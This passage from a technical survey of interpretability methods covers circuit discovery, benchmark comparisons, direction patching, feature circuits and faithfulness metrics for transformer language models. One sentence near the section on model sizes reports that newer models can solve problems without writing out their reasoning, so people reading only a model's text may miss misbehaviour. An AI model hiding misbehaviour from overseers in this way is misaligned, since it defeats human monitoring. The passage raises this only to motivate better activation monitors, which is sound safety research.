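where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the program chooses $c_k$ so that the masks sum to $k$. The loss needs no separate reward for small circuits, because the budget already sets the size. Training produces a ranking, and the top of the ranking gives a circuit of whatever size the researcher wants. Arora and colleagues proved that one step of plain gradient descent would, on average, give a version of integrated gradients, so the rest of the training can be seen as refining a gradient score.

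### Combining searches

Because EAP takes so little compute, researchers often use it to discard edges before running a slower method. Syed and colleagues found that running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept gave better results on the docstring task than EAP alone. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) instead ran Edge Pruning on the edges EAP had kept. They tested EAP, Edge Pruning and the combination on IOI in GPT-2 small, removing about 94% of the edges each time.

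| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 seconds |
| EAP, then Edge Pruning | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 seconds |

The combination took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and lost little accuracy. At this circuit size, EAP alone dropped some of the S-inhibition heads, whose individual scores were low. The combination kept all four because it used EAP only to discard edges with very low scores.

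Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a neural network, called the policy, to do the search itself. The policy learned to remove edges from GPT-2 small across twelve behaviours, with rewards for small circuits that stayed close to the full model. It starts from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest and can remove up to 30 at a time, or all the remaining edges out of one component. Khadka then applied it to seven new behaviours. On subject–verb agreement, after some extra training, the policy found a circuit of 440 edges in about 2,500 forward passes. ACDC found one of 163 edges in about 6,600 passes, and a greedy selection from EAP-IG scores needed 700 edges. Training the policy took about 600,000 passes, and adapting it to each new behaviour took another 40,000. The results show that a search procedure learned on some behaviours can transfer to others, though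 Khadka acknowledges that the method neither uses the least compute nor finds the smallest circuits.

### Comparison on a common benchmark

These methods are hard to compare from their own papers, which use different tasks, circuit sizes and measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, fixed the tasks, the models and the corrupted prompt for each clean one. They test each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. For a circuit $C_k$ containing a share $k$ of the edges, the score is

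$$f(k)=\frac{m(C_k)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model.

MIB has two summary measures. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under $f$ across circuit sizes, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between $f$ and 1, and lower is better. The difference matters when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer and so scores higher than the full model. A method whose circuits scored 2 at every size would have a CPR of 2, twice that of a perfect copy of the model, but a CMD of 1, the same as for circuits that recovered nothing.

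The table gives CMD scores for some of the original entries, all of which use resample ablation with paired prompts. MCQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC is a set of school science questions. The learned mask comes from uniform gradient sampling, Li and Janson's method.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen2.5 0.5B, MCQA | Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | Llama 3.1 8B, ARC (hard) |
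|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

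EAP-IG with blended prompts did best on average across the full benchmark, on both measures. Node-level circuits did badly partly because MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, which quickly uses up the number of edges allowed. Exact patching came first on GPT-2 small but did much worse on Qwen, even though it directly measures the effect of patching each edge, which the gradient methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching is so slow that they used fewer examples, and because the effects of patching edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are patched together.

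The original entries did not include ACDC. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to reproduce the model's behaviour about as well.

In a 2025 competition built on MIB, three teams submitted eight methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that the highest CPR scores generally came from averaging the edge scores of three EAP variants and an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this average reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), kept the EAP-IG scores but chose the edges more carefully, partly by discarding those whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. The team also tried replacing greedy selection with an exact optimiser. This found circuits with much higher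 total scores that were not much more faithful to the model, which suggests that the scores limited faithfulness more than the selection method did.

By September 2026, Matryoshka attribution led the public ranking, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. A perfect copy of the model would score 1, so these circuits far overshoot it. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for allowing this. They also point out that CPR gives small circuits little weight, because half of the area comes from circuits with 50–100% of the edges, where even random selection does fairly well.

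*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared the published Matryoshka circuits with circuits from its own method, JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of components do the most damage when patched together. Over twelve combinations of model and task, its results average a CMD of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka. Random edges scored about 0.7 in MIB's original results, although the JuntaLearner and Matryoshka circuits consisted of nodes. A researcher who wants to know which components can produce the right answer might still choose Matryoshka, but its lead on CPR isn't evidence that its circuits behave like the model.

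### Checking the shortlist

Ranking components by gradients takes little enough compute to cover every component, but the scores are estimates, so researchers normally patch the highest-ranked components exactly before relying on them. For attention heads, they may not need the estimates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads in three models on five tasks and scored how well the top heads reproduced the behaviour, giving more weight to small circuits and no credit for overshooting. Exact patching averaged 0.59, the same as JuntaLearner with one setting per model, while EAP averaged 0.53 and EAP-IG 0.48. Exact patching took seconds to minutes on the two smaller models and up to 97 minutes on Llama 3.1 8B.

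Neurons are harder to measure exactly because a single layer may have more than 14,000 of them. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) limited themselves to 256 exact measurements per layer. They found that it was better to use some of these on a sample from the whole ranking than to use them all on the neurons with the largest estimates. On a given prompt, most of the errors had the same sign, so they took the median error in the sample and added it to every estimate they had not checked.

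This lowered the average error by 17–26% on Gemma 2 9B, 11–24% on Qwen3 14B and 14–18% on Qwen3 32B, compared with checking only the largest estimates for the same running time. A sample of 32 or 64 neurons was enough. Using the errors of the largest estimates to correct the rest made the results worse in eight of nine tests, because those errors were not typical of the rest. On a smaller set of Gemma prompts, the method also had lower error than the Hessian-vector corrections at the settings tested.

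The simpler plan is often enough for a researcher who only wants the most important neurons, since both approaches found nearly all of the true top ten on Gemma. The number of measurements a ranking needs depends on the task. Checking the largest estimates first brought the average error below 1% of the total effect after 32 measurements per layer on subject–verb agreement, 2,416 on IOI and 5,664 on factual recall.

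Neither approach reliably finds a single important component whose gradient score is near zero, as in the $a^2$ example. Such a component never reaches the shortlist, and a sample of 64 from 14,000 neurons will almost certainly miss it. Adding the same correction to every unchecked estimate doesn't change their order. The remaining options are to lengthen the shortlist, as Gu and colleagues did to keep the S-inhibition heads, or to rank the components again with a method such as EAP-IG, which computes gradients at points away from the clean run.

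## Heads, positions, directions and features as units

Every search needs a list of units to ablate, and most searches use attention heads, MLP layers or the edges between them. Ablating a unit removes everything it carries. The four S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, for example, carry one signal for which name repeats and another for where that name first appeared. Ablating a head removes both, so a large effect shows that something in the head's output matters, but not which signal. A head's effects can also cancel out. If one adds 1.5 to the logit difference and another subtracts 1.4, ablating the head lowers the logit difference by only 0.1, and a search may discard it.

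Smaller units can separate jobs that a larger unit combines, but there are many more of them to test. Researchers also have to find some of these units by training, which can produce a unit that changes the model's answer without being part of how the model normally computes it.

### Token positions

In the 32,000-edge graph of GPT-2 small, each head is a single node for all token positions, so an edge is in the circuit at every position or at none. But in the IOI circuit, the induction heads act at the second "Mary" and the name movers act at "to". Wang and colleagues tracked positions by hand, using five token roles shared by all their templates.

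Automatic searches usually add up an edge's scores over all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this causes. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of 0 and ranks last. An edge that scores 2 at only one position ranks below an edge that scores 1.5 at each of two positions, even though 2 is the highest score at any single position.

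To measure the first error, they used edge attribution patching to rank the edges for IOI in GPT-2 small, once with cancellation between positions and once without. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, but by only 3.9% between rankings made by the same method from different samples of prompts. A similar test of the second error gave 17.5%, against 3.6% between samples.

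Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives each component a separate node at every position. It also adds edges for the information that attention carries between positions. To score one of these, the program recomputes the head's output with a single vector taken from the corrupted run: the key or value at the earlier position, or the query at the later one. If $z$ is the head's normal output and $z^*$ the recomputed one, the score is

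$$(z^*-z)\cdot\nabla_z M$$

The attention calculation inside the head is exact, and only the effect on the rest of the model is a gradient estimate.

Averaging these scores over prompts makes sense only if a position means the same thing in every prompt. In the Greater-Than task, one prompt may be about a "war" and another about the "Black Plague", which takes up more tokens and shifts everything after it. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject, and call the list of spans a schema. They score edges on each prompt's own graph, sum the scores of all edges that join the same two spans, and average the sums over prompts. They then pick a circuit from the graph of spans. To test the circuit on a prompt, they replace each chosen edge with all the token-level edges it stands for.

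They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write the schemas and label the prompts. The results improved when they also gave Claude information about which tokens most affected the output of the model under study. Claude's schema for Greater-Than then separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as a human's schema did. Without this information, Claude kept all four digits in one span, even though only the last two determine which endings are valid.

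On Greater-Than, the position-aware circuits were about as faithful as the position-blind ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. They also did better for their size on IOI, in both GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, and on a test of gender bias in Llama 3 8B. Some of this gain is automatic, because a position-blind circuit has to include an edge at every position even if the edge matters at only one. The smaller circuit is also more specific, since it shows where each edge matters. The main restriction is that every prompt must contain the same spans in the same order, which rules out most ordinary text.

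### Patching a single direction

Even at one position, a component's output is a long vector that may carry several signals. Many researchers believe that models represent a signal as a direction in this vector. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, $a$ the original activation and $a'$ the donor's, patching along $v$ gives

$$a_{\text{patched}}=a+(v\cdot a'-v\cdot a)\,v$$

Patching a direction $v$ replaces the activation's component along $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. A common way to find $v$ is distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for the direction whose patch best produces the expected change in the output.

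Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work by activating a path the model does not normally use. Their example is a network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden values and then an output $y$:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3$$

The output is always $x$. The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero, so they call it dormant. The third carries $x$ to the output. The table shows what happens when we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5.

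| What we patch | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second values | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch moves the output all the way to 5, as if that direction carried $x$. But it changes only the first two values, and replacing both completely has no effect. The output moves because the two runs differ in the disconnected value, and patching along the diagonal shifts half of that difference into the dormant value.

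Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are therefore disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the IOI position signal in MLP layer 8 and in the residual stream just after it, both of which lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that MLP layer 8 contributes little. The donor prompts swapped the two opening names, so a successful patch should make the model predict the wrong name. If a patch removes more than 100% of the logit difference, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

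| Patch at the last token | Logit difference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

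As in the toy network, patching one direction in the MLP layer had a far larger effect than patching the whole layer, and most of that effect came from the disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed its disconnected part, and they conclude that it faithfully represents the position signal. This finding is more specific than ablating the S-inhibition heads could give, because it separates the position of the repeated name from its identity.

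Meng and colleagues changed which facts a model recalls by making a rank-one change to an MLP layer's weights. Later researchers found that such edits work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so these edits may also succeed through a dormant path.

We could also describe the toy network as having two real signals that cancel, with the patch changing only one of them. Within the first two values, the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ adds $x$ to the output and the perpendicular direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ subtracts $x$. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but they doubt it fits real models, because almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would then have to contain a cancelling pair.

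Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including some developers of DAS, replied in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most researchers would find intuitive and want to keep. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

The toy network shows why the definition is hard to pin down. Instead of the three hidden values, we can describe the layer with three other perpendicular axes:

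- $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, the supposedly illusory direction, which now carries the whole signal
- $(1,-1,2)/\sqrt6$, which is disconnected
- $(1,-1,-1)/\sqrt3$, which is dormant

After the rotation, the original third value is a mixture of the last two axes, so it counts as the illusion. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in their toy example, but argue that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them.

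That objection is reasonable if the question is which component normally supplies the position signal. Patching all of MLP layer 8 does not weaken the model's answer, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from the 46.7% figure that this layer normally supplies the signal. The objection is weaker if the question is only whether a direction can control the answer.

### Circuits of learned features

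DAS requires the researcher to decide in advance which signal to look for. Sparse dictionary learning is meant to list a model's signals automatically. It became popular because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a software library for finding circuits of features, describe a sparse dictionary as

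$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \tilde h'=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $h$ is an activation, $\tilde h'$ is the dictionary's prediction of a target activation, and $f$ is a function that never gives negative values. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. There are often 32 times as many features as numbers in $h$, but training keeps all but a few of them at zero on any given token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most.

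A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct $h$ itself. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace the layer. A cross-layer transcoder takes one layer's input and contributes to the outputs of that layer and the later ones.

Researchers found the first feature circuits by setting each active feature to zero in turn, which takes one forward pass per feature, or by estimating the effects from gradients. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which give exact edge weights for a single prompt. The method replaces the MLP layers with transcoders and freezes the attention patterns and layer normalisation scaling factors at their values on that prompt. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features and the token embeddings, and one backward pass from the feature gives every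 term.

The transcoders never reproduce the MLP outputs perfectly, so the graph also has error nodes, which hold the difference. Suppose a feature's input is 5, of which 3 comes from one earlier feature, 1 from another and 1 from error nodes. The sum is correct, but a fifth of it has no interpretation. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms if much of what flows through it starts at error nodes.

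A dictionary can miss a surprising amount. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced next-token prediction to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. A circuit needs dictionaries at many layers, which could make prediction even worse. In the same discussion, Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but noted that it is difficult to convert a drop in accuracy into compute. Ameisen and colleagues reported that when cross-layer transcoders replaced all the MLP layers, the model's top prediction stayed the same about half the time.

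For any one prompt, the error nodes and frozen attention make the graph match the original model's output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. A better test is to set a feature to a new value at one position in the original model and check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. The prediction can fail because changing a feature in the original model can alter where the heads attend, but the graph holds attention fixed. For the same reason, an attribution graph often leaves out the features that made a head attend to one token instead of another.

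### Training models with small circuits

OpenAI researchers have tried to avoid dictionaries altogether. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), they object that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the dictionary instead of the model. These circuits can also be very large, and Gao and colleagues cite earlier ones with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

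Gao and colleagues instead trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

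They then used learned masks to find the smallest circuit that reached a target loss on each task. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall loss. A node in these circuits is a single neuron or channel (one number in an attention vector or the residual stream), and an edge is a single nonzero weight. The edges in the IOI circuit are much coarser, since each covers everything one component sends to another.

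The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single marks. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

Gao and colleagues found that keeping only the circuit and fixing everything else at its mean preserved task performance, while ablating only the circuit severely reduced it. They computed the means over the whole training distribution, which makes this a more demanding test than one with closely paired prompts.

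Stronger evidence is that one circuit let researchers predict a mistake. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and closes a list with two brackets instead of one if the average is high enough. A long list should lower the average, and the complete model did wrongly close long nested lists with only one bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

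Sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones, so they also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A test on a different task had a weaker effect, and they describe both results as preliminary.

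*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used single weights as units and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that ordinary neurons were a good unit all along. From preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B, a dense model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how strictly one defines a single job. If the hypothesis is correct, there is less need for learned dictionaries. But the audit figures describe what neurons respond to, and a model whose neurons have clear jobs could still use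 thousands of them for one task.

### Size of model reached

Each kind of unit has reached a different scale.

| Unit | Example of a large model | What researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Edges between components | CodeLlama 13B | Learned a mask over all edges |
| Edges at separate positions | Llama 3 8B | Found circuits for IOI and gender bias |
| Residual stream at one position | Gemma 3 27B | Tested where the model computes its confidence |
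| Single neurons | Qwen3 32B | Ranked neurons by estimated effect |
| Learned features | 14 billion parameters | Built attribution graphs with open-source tools |
| Single weights in sparse models | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Explained a few circuits in full |

These sizes describe different kinds of results. Ranking the neurons in a 32-billion-parameter model does not explain how they work together, while the string-closing circuit almost completely explains a very simple task. Ameisen and colleagues have built attribution graphs for Anthropic's production models, but each graph covers only one prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs is still complex and needs interpretation.

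Two of the main research groups have since moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms completely by breaking it into interpretable parts. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could help with AI safety within 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss misbehaviour. This makes it more urgent to improve monitors that inspect the activations.

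## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality of a whole circuit

Measuring the effect of each part of a proposed circuit separately doesn't show whether the parts work together, so researchers also test the circuit as a whole. They ablate its complement, which is everything outside the circuit, and compare what remains with the full model. Wang and colleagues introduced three criteria for this comparison when they published the IOI circuit, and many later measures are variations of these.

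### The three criteria

Let $N$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on prompts with three unrelated names. $F(C)$ is the resulting logit difference, averaged over IOI prompts. $F(N)$, the same average for the full model, is 3.56.

A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the full model, which means that this gap is small:

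$$|F(N)-F(C)|$$

For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. Formally, for every subset $K$ of the circuit's heads, the incompleteness score should be small:

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(N\setminus K)|$$

If we knock out the same heads in the circuit and in the model, the two should still agree. If the model has a backup part that the circuit lacks, knocking out the part it backs up will break the circuit but not the model.

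A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary heads. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which this score is large:

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

The test removes the set $K$ first to account for redundancy, because a backup head may do almost nothing until the heads it replaces are gone.

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, each scoring at least 1% of the original logit difference of 3.56. This standard is lenient, since the threshold is less than 0.04 and a head needs only one favourable $K$ to pass.

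Completeness is harder to test because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers, and every incompleteness score was small. They then built sets $K$ one head at a time to make the score as large as possible, and the highest score was 3.09. With that set removed from both, the circuit's and the model's preferences for the right name differed by almost as much as the intact model's preference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

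They also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, which was better than that of the circuit with twice as many heads. But it did worse on completeness when random sets or whole groups of heads were removed, because these removals damaged it much more than they damaged the model. When the removed sets were chosen to maximise the incompleteness score, both circuits did about equally badly.

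### Removing the circuit

Later researchers often replace the search over subsets with a single measurement. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model running, and measure how much of the behaviour survives, which should ideally be none. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, they could eliminate the behaviour by ablating a few nodes from a circuit of learned features, but had to ablate hundreds when the nodes were neurons.

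This shortcut is the case of Wang and colleagues' criterion in which $K$ is the whole circuit. It works well if the model has two independent routes to the answer and the circuit includes only one, because the other route still works when the circuit is removed. But it can miss a backup that depends on the circuit.

Suppose components A and B each copy a signal from S, and the output is 1 if either A or B is active. The proposed circuit contains S and A.

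| Removed from both | Circuit's output | Model's output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit passes the faithfulness test in the first row and the shortcut test in the second. Only the third row shows that the circuit is missing B. The 13-head IOI circuit has a similar gap because it lacks the backup name movers.

Even the full criterion can miss heads that cancel each other out, because $K$ contains only heads from inside the circuit. If one head outside the circuit always adds 1 to the score and another always subtracts 1, leaving both out doesn't change the score for any $K$. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* argues that a complete circuit must include components that inhibit the right answer, and recommends selecting edges by the absolute value of their effect. That rule would find both heads if the search tested them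 separately.

### Normalised faithfulness

A gap of 0.46 logits may be small on one task and large on another. Marks and colleagues therefore express faithfulness as a share of the model's performance, measured from the empty circuit $\varnothing$, in which everything is ablated:

$$\Phi(C)=\frac{F(C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(N)-F(\varnothing)}$$

MIB computes the same score at each circuit size. It is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model.

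The meaning of a score between 0 and 1 depends on the empty circuit's logit difference. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.5. If the replacement activations favour neither name, the empty circuit's logit difference is about 0, and a circuit that scores 0.5 has a logit difference of 1.75. If the replacements come from prompts whose answer is the other name, the empty circuit's logit difference is about −3.5. A circuit that scores 0.5 then has a logit difference of 0, so it gives both names the same logit.

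The score can also exceed 1. Suppose some heads add 5 to the logit difference and others subtract 1.5, so the full model's logit difference is 3.5, and the empty circuit's is 0. A circuit with all the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones scores $5/3.5$, or about 1.43. It does better on the task than the model because it is missing part of the model's mechanism.

Including some components of both signs doesn't prevent this. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) selected features that pushed towards either reading of an ambiguous sentence, yet one of its circuits scored 3.48. Scores can also be negative, when the circuit favours the right answer less than the empty circuit does. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an EAP circuit for a three-person version of IOI scored −0.85 on the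 same kind of prompt used to find it.

MIB's CMD score penalises circuits whose faithfulness is above or below 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that this penalises methods for correctly finding harmful components. In the example above, suppose five heads add 1 each and one head subtracts 1.5. A method that ranks heads by absolute effect picks the harmful head first, and the resulting one-head circuit scores −0.43, which is further from 1 than the empty circuit's score of 0. The objection is fair for small circuits, but the penalty disappears once the circuit includes all six heads.

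A circuit's scores depend on the type of ablation and on which parts of the model the researcher leaves unablated as the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared keeping only the edges that the search selected with keeping all outgoing edges of the selected nodes. Keeping all outgoing edges raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Averages and single prompts

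Because $F$ is an average, disagreements in opposite directions can cancel. For example, suppose a task has two prompts, and the empty circuit's logit difference is 0 on both.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| Circuit | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Circuit ÷ model | 0.4 | −2 | −0.8 |

The averages match, so the faithfulness gap is 0 and $\Phi$ is 1. Yet the circuit differs from the model by 3 on each prompt, and on the second the circuit gives the right name and the model the wrong one. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms* divides on each prompt before averaging, which would give −0.8 here. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) suggests averaging the absolute or squared difference on each prompt, and the average absolute difference here is 3.

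Another problem with dividing on each prompt is that the denominator may be close to zero. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. They scored answers by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The table shows three marketing questions put to Llama 3.2 1B.

| Question | Model | Model on corrupted prompt | Circuit | $\Phi$ | Bounded score |
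|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

The last column is their alternative, normalised deviation faithfulness:

$$\text{NDF}(C)=1-\min\big(|1-\Phi(C)|,\,1\big)$$

It always lies between 0 and 1 and treats overshooting and undershooting alike, which makes it safer to average. But it has the same denominator. The circuits for questions 1 and 3 both score 0, although the first is only 0.14 from the model and the second is 1.09 away.

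Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that extreme scores on single prompts are largely benign. They found that the worst scores tend to occur where the model responds weakly to the change from corrupted to clean prompt. A discrepancy of 1 is a quarter of a response of 4, but twice a response of 0.5. This is a good reason to distrust extreme ratios, but it doesn't show that circuits agree with the model on individual prompts, which requires a measure that doesn't divide by the model's response.

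### Looking for the worst prompts

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, used KL divergence to look for the prompts on which a circuit does worst. They tested the hand-found circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion. For each task they took 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and ran the circuit on all million pairs, with resample ablation outside it.

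| KL divergence from the model | IOI | Docstring | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| Maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |

In the worst IOI case, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model strongly favoured "Tiffany". When the activations outside the circuit were replaced with those from a prompt about Samuel, Adam and Daniel, the model's top three predictions were "them", "the" and "Daniel".

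Six of the ten worst IOI pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, although these were only two of the eight possible objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The ten cases alone are weak evidence for this, since four of them use the same clean prompt. In all ten, the right answer is also a name usually given to women and the replacement prompt has only names usually given to men, so the effect of the object can't be separated from that of the names.

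For docstrings, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, which had an argument called "file". The circuit predicted "file" each time, even though the word did not appear in the clean prompt. The Greater-Than circuit performed much better. Its top prediction matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases, which involved starting years such as 1694, for which few endings are valid.

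The averages are high partly because the test is demanding. The corrupted IOI prompts could differ in place and object as well as in names, and KL divergence covers every word the model might predict. A circuit that only explains the choice between two names could therefore get that choice right and still score badly. But in the worst case above, the circuit's top three predictions didn't include either of the prompt's own names.

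A search like this can bound a percentile, but it can't establish the true maximum. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that with 1,049 independent samples, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Their million pairs reuse the same prompts, so they count the pairs as only 1,000 independent samples.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

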